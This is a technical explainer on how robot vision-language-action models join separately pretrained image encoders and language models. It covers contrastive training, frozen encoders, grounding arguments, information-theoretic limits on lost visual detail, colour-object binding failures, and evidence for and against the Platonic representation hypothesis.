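# Grounded and situated multimodal representations for agents, and the limits of training vision and language encoders separately

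## How an agent's vision and language parts are trained and joined

A robot that follows instructions has to connect words with what its cameras record and with what its arm can do. Since 2023 many such robots have run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Developers usually build these models by joining an image-processing network and a language model, both already trained at length on material from the web, and then continuing to train them on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the approach to RT-2, a Google DeepMind system from July 2023.

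The image network and the language model get most of their abilities before the robot has moved, and in some cases before the two have been joined. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect words learned this way to connect only loosely to objects and actions. Others expect web data to supply most of what a robot needs, with a modest amount of robot data added. They disagree partly because "separately" can describe several quite different ways of building the network.

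Take a kitchen robot that receives the instruction "put the red mug in the sink".

### From pixels and letters to vectors

The camera delivers a grid of coloured pixels and the instruction arrives as a string of letters, so a network cannot compare them directly. An encoder is a network that turns such an input into vectors (lists of numbers), which researchers call a representation of the input. The usual image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into one vector (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). Layers of attention then let every patch's vector take up information from the others, so the vector for a patch on the mug's handle also reflects the body of the mug and the counter beneath it. For text, software splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each.

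The contents of these vectors depend on the network's weights, its adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. Pretraining is the first, long round of training, on general data. In later rounds, developers can freeze the pretrained weights, which keeps them fixed, or fine-tune them, which trains them further. A frozen image encoder produces the same vectors for a picture of the mug before and after the robot training, so only other parts of the network can learn from the robot data. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) warns that the policy must then rely on the encoder to have already captured everything that matters for action, including each object's precise location.

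### How image encoders learn

Many robot models use an image encoder trained on captioned images. The standard example of this training is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. At each training step, the encoders were trained to match each image to its text within a batch of 32,768 pairs.

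For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $x_i$ be the vector for image $i$ and $y_i$ the vector for its caption, both scaled to length one. Their dot product $x_i \cdot y_i$ is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the loss is

$$
L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)
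$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$. Training pushes both towards 1 by moving matching vectors together and the rest apart, hence the name contrastive loss. The number $t$, which training also adjusts, sets how strongly small differences in score affect these probabilities. Suppose a photograph of the red mug scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of the three other captions in the batch. At $t=10$ the right caption gets a probability of about 48%, and at $t=100$ more than 99.9%.

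Two features of this loss matter for the robot. First, it treats every other caption in the batch as unrelated to the picture. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect, since two photographs in one batch may both show red mugs. Second, it only requires the encoder to capture enough to tell the captions apart. If the other pictures show a dog and a bridge, "mug" is enough to identify the right caption, and recording that the handle points left doesn't help.

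Zhai and colleagues replaced the loss with a simpler one in an encoder they named SigLIP. The new loss classifies each of the $N^2$ possible pairings separately as a match or not, so the computation no longer has to compare a pair with the whole batch. They tried batches of up to a million pairs and found that the benefit of larger batches levelled off at around 32,000. SigLIP's successors remain the common choice. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine highest-ranked combinations of encoder and language model all used a version of SigLIP 2.

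Such encoders are "trained with language" only in the sense that captions shaped their image vectors. Builders of vision-language models usually keep the image half, discard the text half, and attach a different and much larger language model that was not involved in that training.

Other encoders learn from images alone. Meta's DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) is a large example. During training, the network receives two large and eight small crops of each image and learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. It also learns to predict the vectors of hidden patches. The team drew 1.689 billion images from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images and added smaller datasets. SigLIP 2 processed more than 40 billion image-text pairs during training.

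To find out what an encoder's vectors contain, researchers often freeze the encoder and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. Siméoni and colleagues used one to compare training data in shortened runs. The encoder trained on their curated images classified ImageNet pictures with 87.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for one trained on unsorted images. They also found that classification kept improving as training continued, while segmentation, the task of marking which patches belong to which object, got worse after roughly 200,000 steps. This matters for a robot reaching for a mug, which must locate the mug as well as recognize it. To counter the decline in segmentation, they added a loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network.

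### How language models learn

A language model trains on text by predicting the next token. As Vo explains, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of such predictions. With $w_1$ for the first token, $w_2$ for the second and so on, a sequence of four tokens has the probability

$$
P(w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4)=P(w_1)\,P(w_2\mid w_1)\,P(w_3\mid w_1 w_2)\,P(w_4\mid w_1 w_2 w_3)
$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token that follows. After "she rinsed the mug and left it in the", a well-trained model gives "sink" a much higher probability than "sky". It can do this from patterns among words, without any images, which is why people dispute whether its words mean anything to it.

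### The usual recipe

Image vectors and word vectors come out of separate training in different lengths and unrelated coordinates, so builders put a small connecting layer, the projector, between the two. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, used the plainest one possible, a single trainable matrix $W$:

$$
H_v = W Z_v
$$

Here $Z_v$ holds the vectors from a CLIP image encoder and $H_v$ holds vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes image patches and words in one stream. The combined system is a vision-language model, and it is trained to predict the next token of a text that goes with an image. More recent projectors are slightly larger. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the one in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as a two-layer network that also compresses each block of four neighbouring patch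 vectors into one.

Robot builders call the pretrained vision-language model the backbone and add a way to output actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open system of this kind in detail. It combines two image encoders (SigLIP, which learned from image-text pairs, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone), a projector, and Llama 2, a text-trained language model with 7 billion parameters. Training on about a million image-text and text-only examples turned these parts into a vision-language model, and further training on 970,000 robot demonstrations turned that into a robot model. The two encoders and Llama 2 had probably been pretrained on trillions of tokens in total.

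The computation for the mug follows the description in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Each of the two image encoders produces 256 patch vectors from the camera picture. The system joins the two vectors for each patch end to end, passes them through the projector, and places the results in a sequence with the vectors for "put the red mug in the sink". Llama 2 processes the sequence and outputs seven numbers: how far to move the gripper along three axes, how far to turn it about three axes, and whether to open or close it. The robot makes this small movement, takes a new picture, and repeats the computation.

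A language model outputs tokens, so the numbers that describe a robot's movements have to be converted into tokens. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes how OpenVLA's developers replaced the 256 least-used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary with codes for movements, so that words and movements share one vocabulary. They kept the ordinary next-token loss but computed it only on the movement codes.

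There are other ways to get movements out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, append one learnable token, the action query, to the image and text tokens, and let a small network turn the backbone's output for that token into a series of movements:

$$
\text{action}=\text{MLP}(\text{VLM}([\text{image tokens},\ \text{text tokens},\ \text{action query}]))
$$

MLP is the small network and VLM is the vision-language model. The added parts make up less than 1% of the parameters, so the team can swap backbones and compare the results. Many newer systems instead attach an action expert, a smaller network that produces continuous movements. In either case, the assembled system computes a policy, which maps the robot's observations to its actions. Kadam and Parsa write it as $\pi(A_t\mid o_t)$, where $o_t$ combines the camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's joints,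 and $A_t$ is a short sequence of future actions.

### Four degrees of separation

The recipe leaves open how much the parts train on each other's data, and there are four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Data that links images to words | Weights that robot data changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only plus text-only | None | None | DINOv3 beside Llama 2 |
| Caption training | Image-caption pairs | None | CLIP, SigLIP 2 |
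| Frozen backbone | Captions and questions about images | The action part | GR00T N1.5 |
| All parts trained on action | Captions, questions, robot instructions | All | OpenVLA |

Testing whether vision and language models trained in isolation arrive at similar representations requires a vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text. An encoder like CLIP would spoil the comparison because captions have shaped its vectors. The debate over lost visual detail concerns encoders trained on captions, whose training loss fixes what their vectors record before they are joined to a language model that must answer questions about details such as handles and positions.

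In arguments about meaning, "isolated" usually means cut off from the world, so a system trained on billions of captions still counts as isolated if it has never acted. In *An Interactive Agent Foundation Model*, Durante, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) object to this kind of isolation, which comes from training on internet data instead of in physical or virtual environments. They also make a more technical objection to the then dominant way of building multimodal systems, which was to freeze a pretrained model for each modality and train only small layers between them. Studies of freezing, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, instead start with vision and language parts that have already trained together for a long time, and examine whether these should be kept separate from action.

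Joint training, which means updating the vision, language and action parts together on one objective, can still start from parts that were trained separately. Durante and colleagues trained their whole 277-million-parameter model together on text, video and actions, but initialised it with CLIP's image encoder and OPT-125M, a small language model trained on text. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies without any pretrained backbone, as a lower bound for comparison.

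Backbones increasingly train on images and text together from an earlier stage. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) recounts that the developers of Qwen 2.5 VL pretrained the image encoder with a CLIP-style loss, then unfroze the whole model to train on questions about images. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), Qwen3.5 trained natively on interleaved text, images and video. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that robot builders increasingly choose backbones whose language part was pretrained together with vision. Joining separately trained, frozen vision and language parts with a thin layer is therefore more typical of systems from 2022 and 2023 than of current ones.

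The distinction between frozen and fine-tuned components has also become less clear. NVIDIA kept the backbone of its humanoid model GR00T N1.5 frozen throughout, then unfroze the top four layers in N1.6. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* deliberately starts from robot models whose earlier training had updated the image encoder, then freezes that encoder while adapting them to its own robot. A report that an encoder was frozen is therefore of little use unless it specifies the stage of training.

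### Grounding, situated learning and three kinds of novelty

Grounding has a narrow and a broad use. In *VisualAgentBench* (2024) it is the ability to associate language concepts with what appears in an image, so a model that draws a box around the red mug has grounded the phrase. When Durante and colleagues describe models that lack grounding in an environment, they are making a claim about where the training data came from. Here grounding means linking words to the things, properties and actions they refer to, well enough to act on them. By this definition, a robot must locate the mug, grasp its handle and treat "in the sink" as a place to let go. The difference showed up in practice in *VisualAgentBench*, which reported that models good at captions and object recognition could still struggle with the same skills inside an embodied task.

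Situated learning means learning from an agent's own stream of observations and actions in an environment, rather than from a fixed set of images or texts. Robot demonstrations only partly fit this definition. The images come from the robot's cameras and the movements from its joints, but a person controlled the robot, and all the data was collected before training began. A policy that learns from its own attempts, including the failed ones, is a clearer case of situated learning. Co-training mixes robot data with other material, such as captioned images, in the same run, so it adds data that is not situated.

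An agent generalises when it succeeds in situations that its training did not contain. These situations can be new in three ways, which are often treated as one. The object may be new, such as a mug with a shape or colour that appeared in no demonstration. The scene may be new, such as a kitchen where the robot has never worked, with different light and a different counter. Or the objects and scene may be familiar but the combination of words new, as when the robot is told to put the mug in the sink after demonstrations that only showed the mug going onto the shelf and a bowl going into the sink. Researchers call success in this last case systematic generalisation.

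Different training data seems to help robots with different kinds of generalisation, which a single average would not show. Kadam and Parsa summarise experiments in which Physical Intelligence removed one source of training data at a time from its robot model π0.5. Data from other robots and environments was important for performance in unseen homes. Web data mainly helped with objects that the robot data lacked, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

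Tests also differ in what they hold constant. Zhang and colleagues train on three simulated environments of the CALVIN benchmark and test in a fourth, over 1,000 sequences of five tasks each, to measure performance in a new scene. An unfamiliar home changes both the scene and the objects but may leave the instructions as they were. Failure on new combinations of words is the easiest to miss, because a policy can succeed through a shortcut, a pattern in the training data that yields the right output without the intended understanding. If every demonstration with a mug on the counter ended with the mug in the sink, the robot will put it there whatever the instruction, and only a different request, such as putting it on the shelf, will expose the fault.

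## Arguments for and against training vision and language separately

The oldest argument against building an agent from separately trained parts is about meaning. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters the learner can't interpret. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already had a first language and impossible for someone who didn't, and added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. Training a language model on text comes close to that situation.

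Harnad argued that connecting a text-trained system to a camera would not ground its words, because most of the problem is picking out the things that words refer to, and adding sensors to a language module leaves that unsolved. He proposed building "from the ground up" instead, starting with two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations are close copies of what the senses receive, and they let an animal or machine tell two horses apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that separate horses from everything else, and names attach to these. Once a learner has grounded "horse" and "stripes" this way, it can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes and recognise one on first sight.

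Although the usual recipe for robot models resembles the arrangement Harnad rejected, an encoder that learned from captions has already linked images to names, which is roughly the job Harnad gave to neural networks. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the circle of definitions stops being a problem once enough of the defining words are grounded, and asks how many that takes. If a modest vocabulary is enough, a language model could learn the rest by description, as in Harnad's zebra example. Harnad also accepted that an AI system that performs well needs no intrinsic meaning, although grounding might improve performance in robotics and machine vision. A robot also needs something like Harnad's iconic representations, because a categorical representation of mugs would, by design, leave out which way a handle points.

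Philosophers have since taken up the same problem for neural networks, whose "symbols" are vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the dispute is about one of them, reference, which concerns whether an internal representation is about something in the world. In their view, linking words to images only connects one internal representation to another, and the image vectors still need their own link to the world. They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference, and that some text-only models may achieve it, particularly after training on human feedback. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree. On either view, a model whose word "mug" refers to mugs may still be unable to locate a particular mug's handle, which is a problem for anyone building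 a robot.

### What experience adds

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, rank learners by what they have access to: a small curated corpus, the internet's text, perception, action in an environment, and social life. To show what access adds, they ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with only the small corpus can tell little more than that all three are nouns for things one can hold. Internet text adds that oranges and baseballs roll. A learner with images may see how easily each object deforms, but will probably misjudge how much force it can take. A learner that has handled them knows that the orange and the baseball have similar weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have peels.

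Some of their specific predictions have turned out wrong. They expected text-only learners to struggle with a sentence about parking a car in a compact space because it "looked (big/small) enough", and even learners with endless video to fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee. Language models now answer both. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case from Bender and Koller, who in 2020 imagined an octopus that learns English by tapping a telegraph cable between two castaways. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, yet language models often give plausible replies to such questions. This may be because people have written a great deal about everyday objects like plates, cars and coconuts.

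Text can't supply all the facts about the particular object in front of a robot. Gauthier and Mordatch (2016), in *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning*, describe an agent that carries a box of eggs and learns about its surroundings only through text. It asks whether there is a table nearby, is told there is one to its left, and puts the box down on it. The table is missing a leg, and the eggs break. The agent could have asked about the legs, or whether the table was on fire, but it can't ask about everything that might go wrong.

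A camera can show some properties of an object, such as a missing leg, but not others. *Embodied Language Learning* (Amin and Rayz, 2024) gives weight and hardness as properties that an agent learns by handling objects, and the emptiness of an opaque container as something it learns by lifting. These examples support adding touch and action to training. They are less relevant to whether vision and language should be trained together, because joint training on camera images alone would still not reveal the container's weight.

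### What a frozen encoder can pass on

Durante and colleagues object to systems built from frozen parts on engineering grounds rather than grounds of meaning. They argue that errors in either part will probably carry over to the whole system, because later training never adjusts the part that makes them. They also raise the possibility that, without pretraining across modalities, the system would be worse at linking information between them. The strength of this second claim depends on how similar separately trained representations already are, which is the subject of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Information theory gives an exact limit for the first claim.

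Let $V$ be the camera image, $L$ the instruction, $A$ the right action, and $Z$ the vectors that the frozen encoder computes from $V$. The conditional mutual information $I(A;V\mid L)$ measures, in bits, how much the image reduces uncertainty about the right action for someone who already knows the instruction. The chain rule of information theory splits the information in $V$ and $Z$ together in two ways:

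$$
I(A;V,Z\mid L)=I(A;V\mid L)+I(A;Z\mid V,L)=I(A;Z\mid L)+I(A;V\mid Z,L)
$$

The encoder computes $Z$ from $V$ alone, so $Z$ adds nothing for someone who has $V$, and $I(A;Z\mid V,L)=0$. That leaves

$$
I(A;Z\mid L)=I(A;V\mid L)-I(A;V\mid Z,L)\le I(A;V\mid L)
$$

The subtracted term is the information about the action that the image contains and $Z$ doesn't, which the encoder has lost. It can't be negative. Every later layer works from $Z$ and $L$, so by the same reasoning none can carry more information about the right action than $Z$ does. This is a form of the data processing inequality.

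Suppose the instruction is to pick up the red mug, and that the handle points left in half of the images and right in the other half. The gripper has to approach from the handle's side. The image settles which side that is, so it carries one bit about the action. Both pictures have the caption "a red mug on a counter", and suppose the encoder gives them the same $Z$. Then $Z$ carries zero bits. The policy can't treat the two cases differently, so it reaches left with the same probability $q$ in both, and succeeds with probability

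$$
\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12
$$

A larger language model, a better action expert or a million more demonstrations would leave success at 50%. More generally, the best possible success rate is the average over $Z$ of the highest probability that any one action is correct. If the encoder merges the two kinds of picture in a fifth of cases, the limit rises to $0.8+0.2\times0.5=90\%$. If 70% of handles point right, a policy that always reaches right will succeed 70% of the time and would look fairly competent when tested in the same kitchens.

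Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call this merging "aliasing". By one of their definitions, a representation is sufficient if any two states it merges have the same optimal action. In a four-state example, merging two states that needed different actions cut the best achievable return from 1.0 to 0.5.

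That example also gives reason to doubt that learning from an agent's own experience is enough to solve the problem. The harmful representation was optimal for a common training objective, which makes the representation of one state predictive of the next but leaves out the agent's action. A second objective, which recovers the action from the states before and after it, can discard information about things the agent doesn't control, such as a traffic light. Rakelly and colleagues proved that a third objective, which predicts the next state's representation from the current one and the action, is sufficient for every task, assuming ideal data and optimisation.

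The 50% limit holds only while $Z$ is the policy's sole source of information about the handle. Fine-tuning the encoder changes $Z$ and can make the two mugs distinguishable. A second image encoder, such as the DINOv2 encoder that OpenVLA uses alongside SigLIP, may keep information the first one lost. A camera on the robot's wrist or a second attempt after a failure would also help. The argument therefore counts against freezing an encoder that has lost information the task needs, but not against pretraining an encoder separately and then fine-tuning it.

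### Lost detail and unread detail

Training on captions does little to make an encoder keep the handle's direction. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) presents the argument that an image vector trained this way is approximately minimal, meaning that it contains little beyond what the image shares with its caption. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) calls information that only one modality has "unique", and argues that standard contrastive training discards it even when the task depends on it. The handle's direction is unique information in this sense. But both arguments describe an idealised optimum. The loss doesn't require the encoder to drop the handle's direction, and an encoder with hundreds of patch vectors per image has room for much more than a caption contains.

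When a robot reaches for the wrong side, then, the cause may be that $Z$ lacks the handle's direction, or that $Z$ contains it in a form the later layers haven't learned to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain the difference with encrypted messages. In the standard theory, an intercepted message contains the sender's plans in full, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader without the key learns almost nothing. So they define information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors:

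$$
I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)
$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach, first without the input $X$ and then with it. Decryption raises usable information but leaves ordinary mutual information unchanged. A projector or a language model can likewise raise the usable information about a handle's direction when that direction is awkwardly encoded. Only lost detail puts a hard limit on the robot, because more training of the later layers can fix awkward encoding even with the encoder frozen.

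If a probe, meaning a classifier trained on frozen vectors, finds the handle in new images, the vectors contain the information needed to locate it. If the probe fails, a more powerful one might still succeed. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes a probe closer to what robots need. It freezes the part of each model that produces the visual representation, trains a probe to predict the robot's next few movements, and checks the predictions on held-out episodes. A poor score could come from a weak representation, but also from a probe that is too simple or recorded movements that are erratic.

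Durante and colleagues' claim about inherited errors needs the same qualification. Later layers can learn to correct for an encoder that places red mugs unusually close to orange ones, unless it gives both the same vector.

### Matching captions without matching colours to objects

A kitchen may contain a red mug and a blue bowl, or a blue mug and a red bowl. Telling these apart requires binding, or knowing which features belong to the same object. CLIP's contrastive loss rarely requires binding, because few batches contain a caption with the colours swapped. If one caption in a million described a blue mug with a red bowl, about one in thirty of CLIP's batches would contain such a caption. In the other batches, an encoder that records "red, blue, mug, bowl" with no pairing can choose the right caption as well as one that pairs each colour with its object.

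In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether models match attributes to the right objects. They showed models an image with a correct caption and a version with the attributes swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly in 62% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. They also scrambled the word order in the captions of two standard retrieval datasets, and most models matched images to the scrambled captions almost as well as to the originals. A good retrieval score therefore doesn't show that a model avoids this weakness. Two other caption-trained models, BLIP and X-VLM, scored 88% and 87% on the attribute test, so training on captions doesn't always lead to this failure. Adding scrambled captions and very similar images to each training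 batch also improved the results considerably.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) derives the failure from assumptions about how CLIP arranges its vectors. Suppose that an attribute shifts an object's vector slightly, and by the same amount for either object. In simplified form, for a mug vector $m$, a bowl vector $b$, and shifts $r$ for red and $u$ for blue, adding up the objects in each scene gives

$$
(m+r)+(b+u)=(m+u)+(b+r)
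$$

The two kitchens get the same vector. If real encoders behaved exactly like this, they would lose track of which colour goes with which object, and the limit on frozen encoders would apply to any instruction that mentions a colour.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers could identify the attributes of particular objects from CLIP's image vectors with about 90% accuracy in simple two-object scenes. Accuracy fell to around 60% in crowded scenes, still well above chance. The image vectors therefore keep some information about which attributes belong to which object, but comparing them with caption vectors makes poor use of it.

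Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much binding information several pretrained vision transformers retain. They define this as the mutual information between a representation and the list of objects present, where a red mug and a blue mug count as different objects. They used probes to estimate how uncertain the list remains once the representation is known. A weak probe overstates that uncertainty and so understates the information. The single summary vector for an image contained less than half of the binding information, mostly in a quadratic form that a linear probe can miss but a probe that multiplies pairs of entries can extract. The full set of patch vectors contained almost all of it.

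Robot models such as OpenVLA use the vision encoder's patch vectors. So when a robot picks up the wrong-coloured mug in a scene like those Huang and colleagues tested, the model more likely failed to use the colour information in those vectors than the encoder failed to capture it. Their finding is about which features belong to the same object, so whether the vectors also capture the direction of the mug's handle would need a separate test.

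### The case for separate training

Robot data is scarce, and the shortage is greatest for language. CLIP's image-text pairs outnumber OpenVLA's demonstrations by about 400 to one. Each demonstration contains many images, but usually only one instruction. Amin and Rayz add that recording data from a robot's own viewpoint is slow and expensive, and that someone then has to describe it in words. A model that learned language only from demonstrations would have a tiny vocabulary.

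This is a strong argument for pretraining on web data. It is a weaker one for keeping vision and language apart during that pretraining, because the web also supplies images and text together, and recent backbones are trained on both from an early stage. It does favour some text-only training, because there is so much text. Web data also has limits. Amin and Rayz note that RT-2 gained no new motions from being trained on web and robot data together. Joint training can also reduce a model's general language ability, as it did in PaLM-E, a language model fine-tuned for embodied tasks. The smaller versions lost the most, and freezing the language model would have prevented the loss.

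Text also contains more perceptual structure than Harnad's dictionary suggests. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared text-trained models' vectors for colour words with the colours' positions in a space where distance approximates the difference people see. The two arrangements matched more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, and recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places from their names. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, gave GPT-3 a few examples of a word such as "left" in a small grid world written out as text. The largest version could then use related words, such as "right", that were not in the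 examples.

Language models presumably learn how colours or places relate to one another because people write about similar colours in similar ways and mention neighbouring cities together. This is useful to a robot because a few paired examples can then link many words to what it perceives. The robot still needs those examples, because a model can place "red" next to "orange" without having learned which pixels are red, and representing where Paris lies on the globe does not help it find the sink.

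The remaining practical argument for separate training is that a builder can replace the image encoder when a better one appears. Shiba (2026), in *The Compression Gap*, tested whether a better encoder improves the robot's performance, using ten simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The study compared a policy that produced continuous movements with one that represented each series of 32 movements with eight tokens from a codebook of 1,000, which limits it to about 80 bits per series. Shiba computed the features of the three newer encoders in advance, so training on robot data could not change them.

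| Image encoder | Success with continuous movements | Success with movement tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.4% | 53.8% |
| SigLIP | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| DINOv2 | 63.8% | 51.0% |

When the policy predicted continuous movements, replacing ResNet-18 with SigLIP added 21 points, and 26 points in a larger version of the policy. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, scored highest, though its one-point lead over SigLIP 2 is too small to mean much with 500 trials per score. When the policy predicted tokens, better encoders gave no consistent gain. Shiba's explanation is again the data processing inequality, applied to a later stage, where extra detail from the encoder can't get through once the codebook is the narrowest point.

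The bottleneck explanation doesn't fully fit the token results, because a bottleneck would keep scores flat. Replacing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 lowered success by 13 points, and in the larger policy SigLIP raised it from 48.0% to 58.4%. Each score is the best of several checkpoints from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The gain with continuous movements is large enough to take seriously, and it came from a frozen encoder that had never been trained on robot data.

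## Do separately trained vision and language models agree?

DINOv2, the encoder with the highest score in Shiba's comparison, learned from images alone, and Llama 2 learned from text alone. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models like these represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, whatever kind of data they train on. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Photographs and sentences would be two sets of shadows cast by the same objects. If the hypothesis holds, training the vision and language models separately does an agent little harm, because joining them only requires translating between two versions of one representation.

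Part of the argument is about scale. A model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, and a larger model is more likely to find the best of them. The other part is mathematical. Huh and colleagues consider a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under ideal conditions, its vectors satisfy

$$
f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c
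$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. Mugs and sinks appear together more often than chance would produce, in photographs and in sentences alike, so both kinds of model should give them similar vectors. If every event had exactly one photograph and one description, the probabilities would be the same for images and text, and so would the similarities. Real captions break this condition, since "a red mug on a counter" fits thousands of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that agreement can rise only as far as the information that images and captions share.

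### Counting shared neighbours

Since the two models' vectors don't share coordinates, Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods. They take $n$ images with captions. For each image they find the $k$ other images with the closest vectors, and for its caption the $k$ other captions with the closest vectors. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between the two lists:

$$
s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}
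$$

It is 1 if the lists always match and 0 if they never overlap. Here is an invented example with five captioned photographs and $k=2$:

| Item | Two nearest photographs | Two nearest captions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | blue mug, bowl | blue mug, bowl | 2 of 2 |
| Blue mug | red mug, bowl | red mug, plate | 1 of 2 |
| Bowl | plate, red mug | plate, blue mug | 1 of 2 |
| Plate | bowl, blue mug | bowl, blue mug | 2 of 2 |
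| Dog | plate, bowl | red mug, blue mug | 0 of 2 |

The score is $(1+0.5+0.5+1+0)/5=0.6$, only slightly above chance. For each item, each model picks two of the four others, so two unrelated models would have an expected overlap of $k/(n-1)=2/4=0.5$.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and measured how much each pair's 10 nearest neighbours ($k=10$) overlapped between a vision model and a language model. Chance overlap is about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better had neighbourhoods more like those of vision models, and the score reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement with most of the differences unexplained.

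Some of the support for the hypothesis came from other, global measures, which compare all the distances between items at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these measures give models with high-dimensional vectors a positive score even when the models are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models. To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between images and captions, reran the whole procedure each time, including the search over layers, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the convergence on global measures largely disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained.

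### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the surviving part in April. With only 1,024 items, a photograph's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models can pick the same one because there is no better match. So they kept the same queries and enlarged the collection the models searched. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, and at $k=1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they increased $k$ with the collection, at one neighbour per hundred items, the score stayed stable.

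A simplified calculation shows why this pattern points to shared categories. Suppose a collection contains 50 kinds of scene in equal numbers, and both models always pick neighbours of the right kind but choose among them independently. With 1,000 items there are 19 others of each kind, so the expected score at $k=10$ is $10/19$, or about 0.53. With 15 million items there are 300,000 of each kind, and the score at $k=10$ drops to about 0.00003. At $k=150{,}000$, again 1% of the collection, it is 0.5. In both collections the models agree only on the kind of scene, but the score at $k=10$ shows this only in the larger one.

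To check whether the drop was a quirk of the measure, Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models of different sizes. Those scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Two vision models still pick many of the same neighbours among millions of pictures, but a vision model and a language model tend to pick different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model may retrieve cars in the same pose, while the language model may retrieve captions about the same make.

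The real scores fell about 17-fold while the collection grew almost 15,000-fold, a much smaller drop than the simplified calculation predicts. Most of the matches left at the largest scales were near-duplicate pictures that the team's filtering had missed, so the smaller drop may not indicate any finer agreement.

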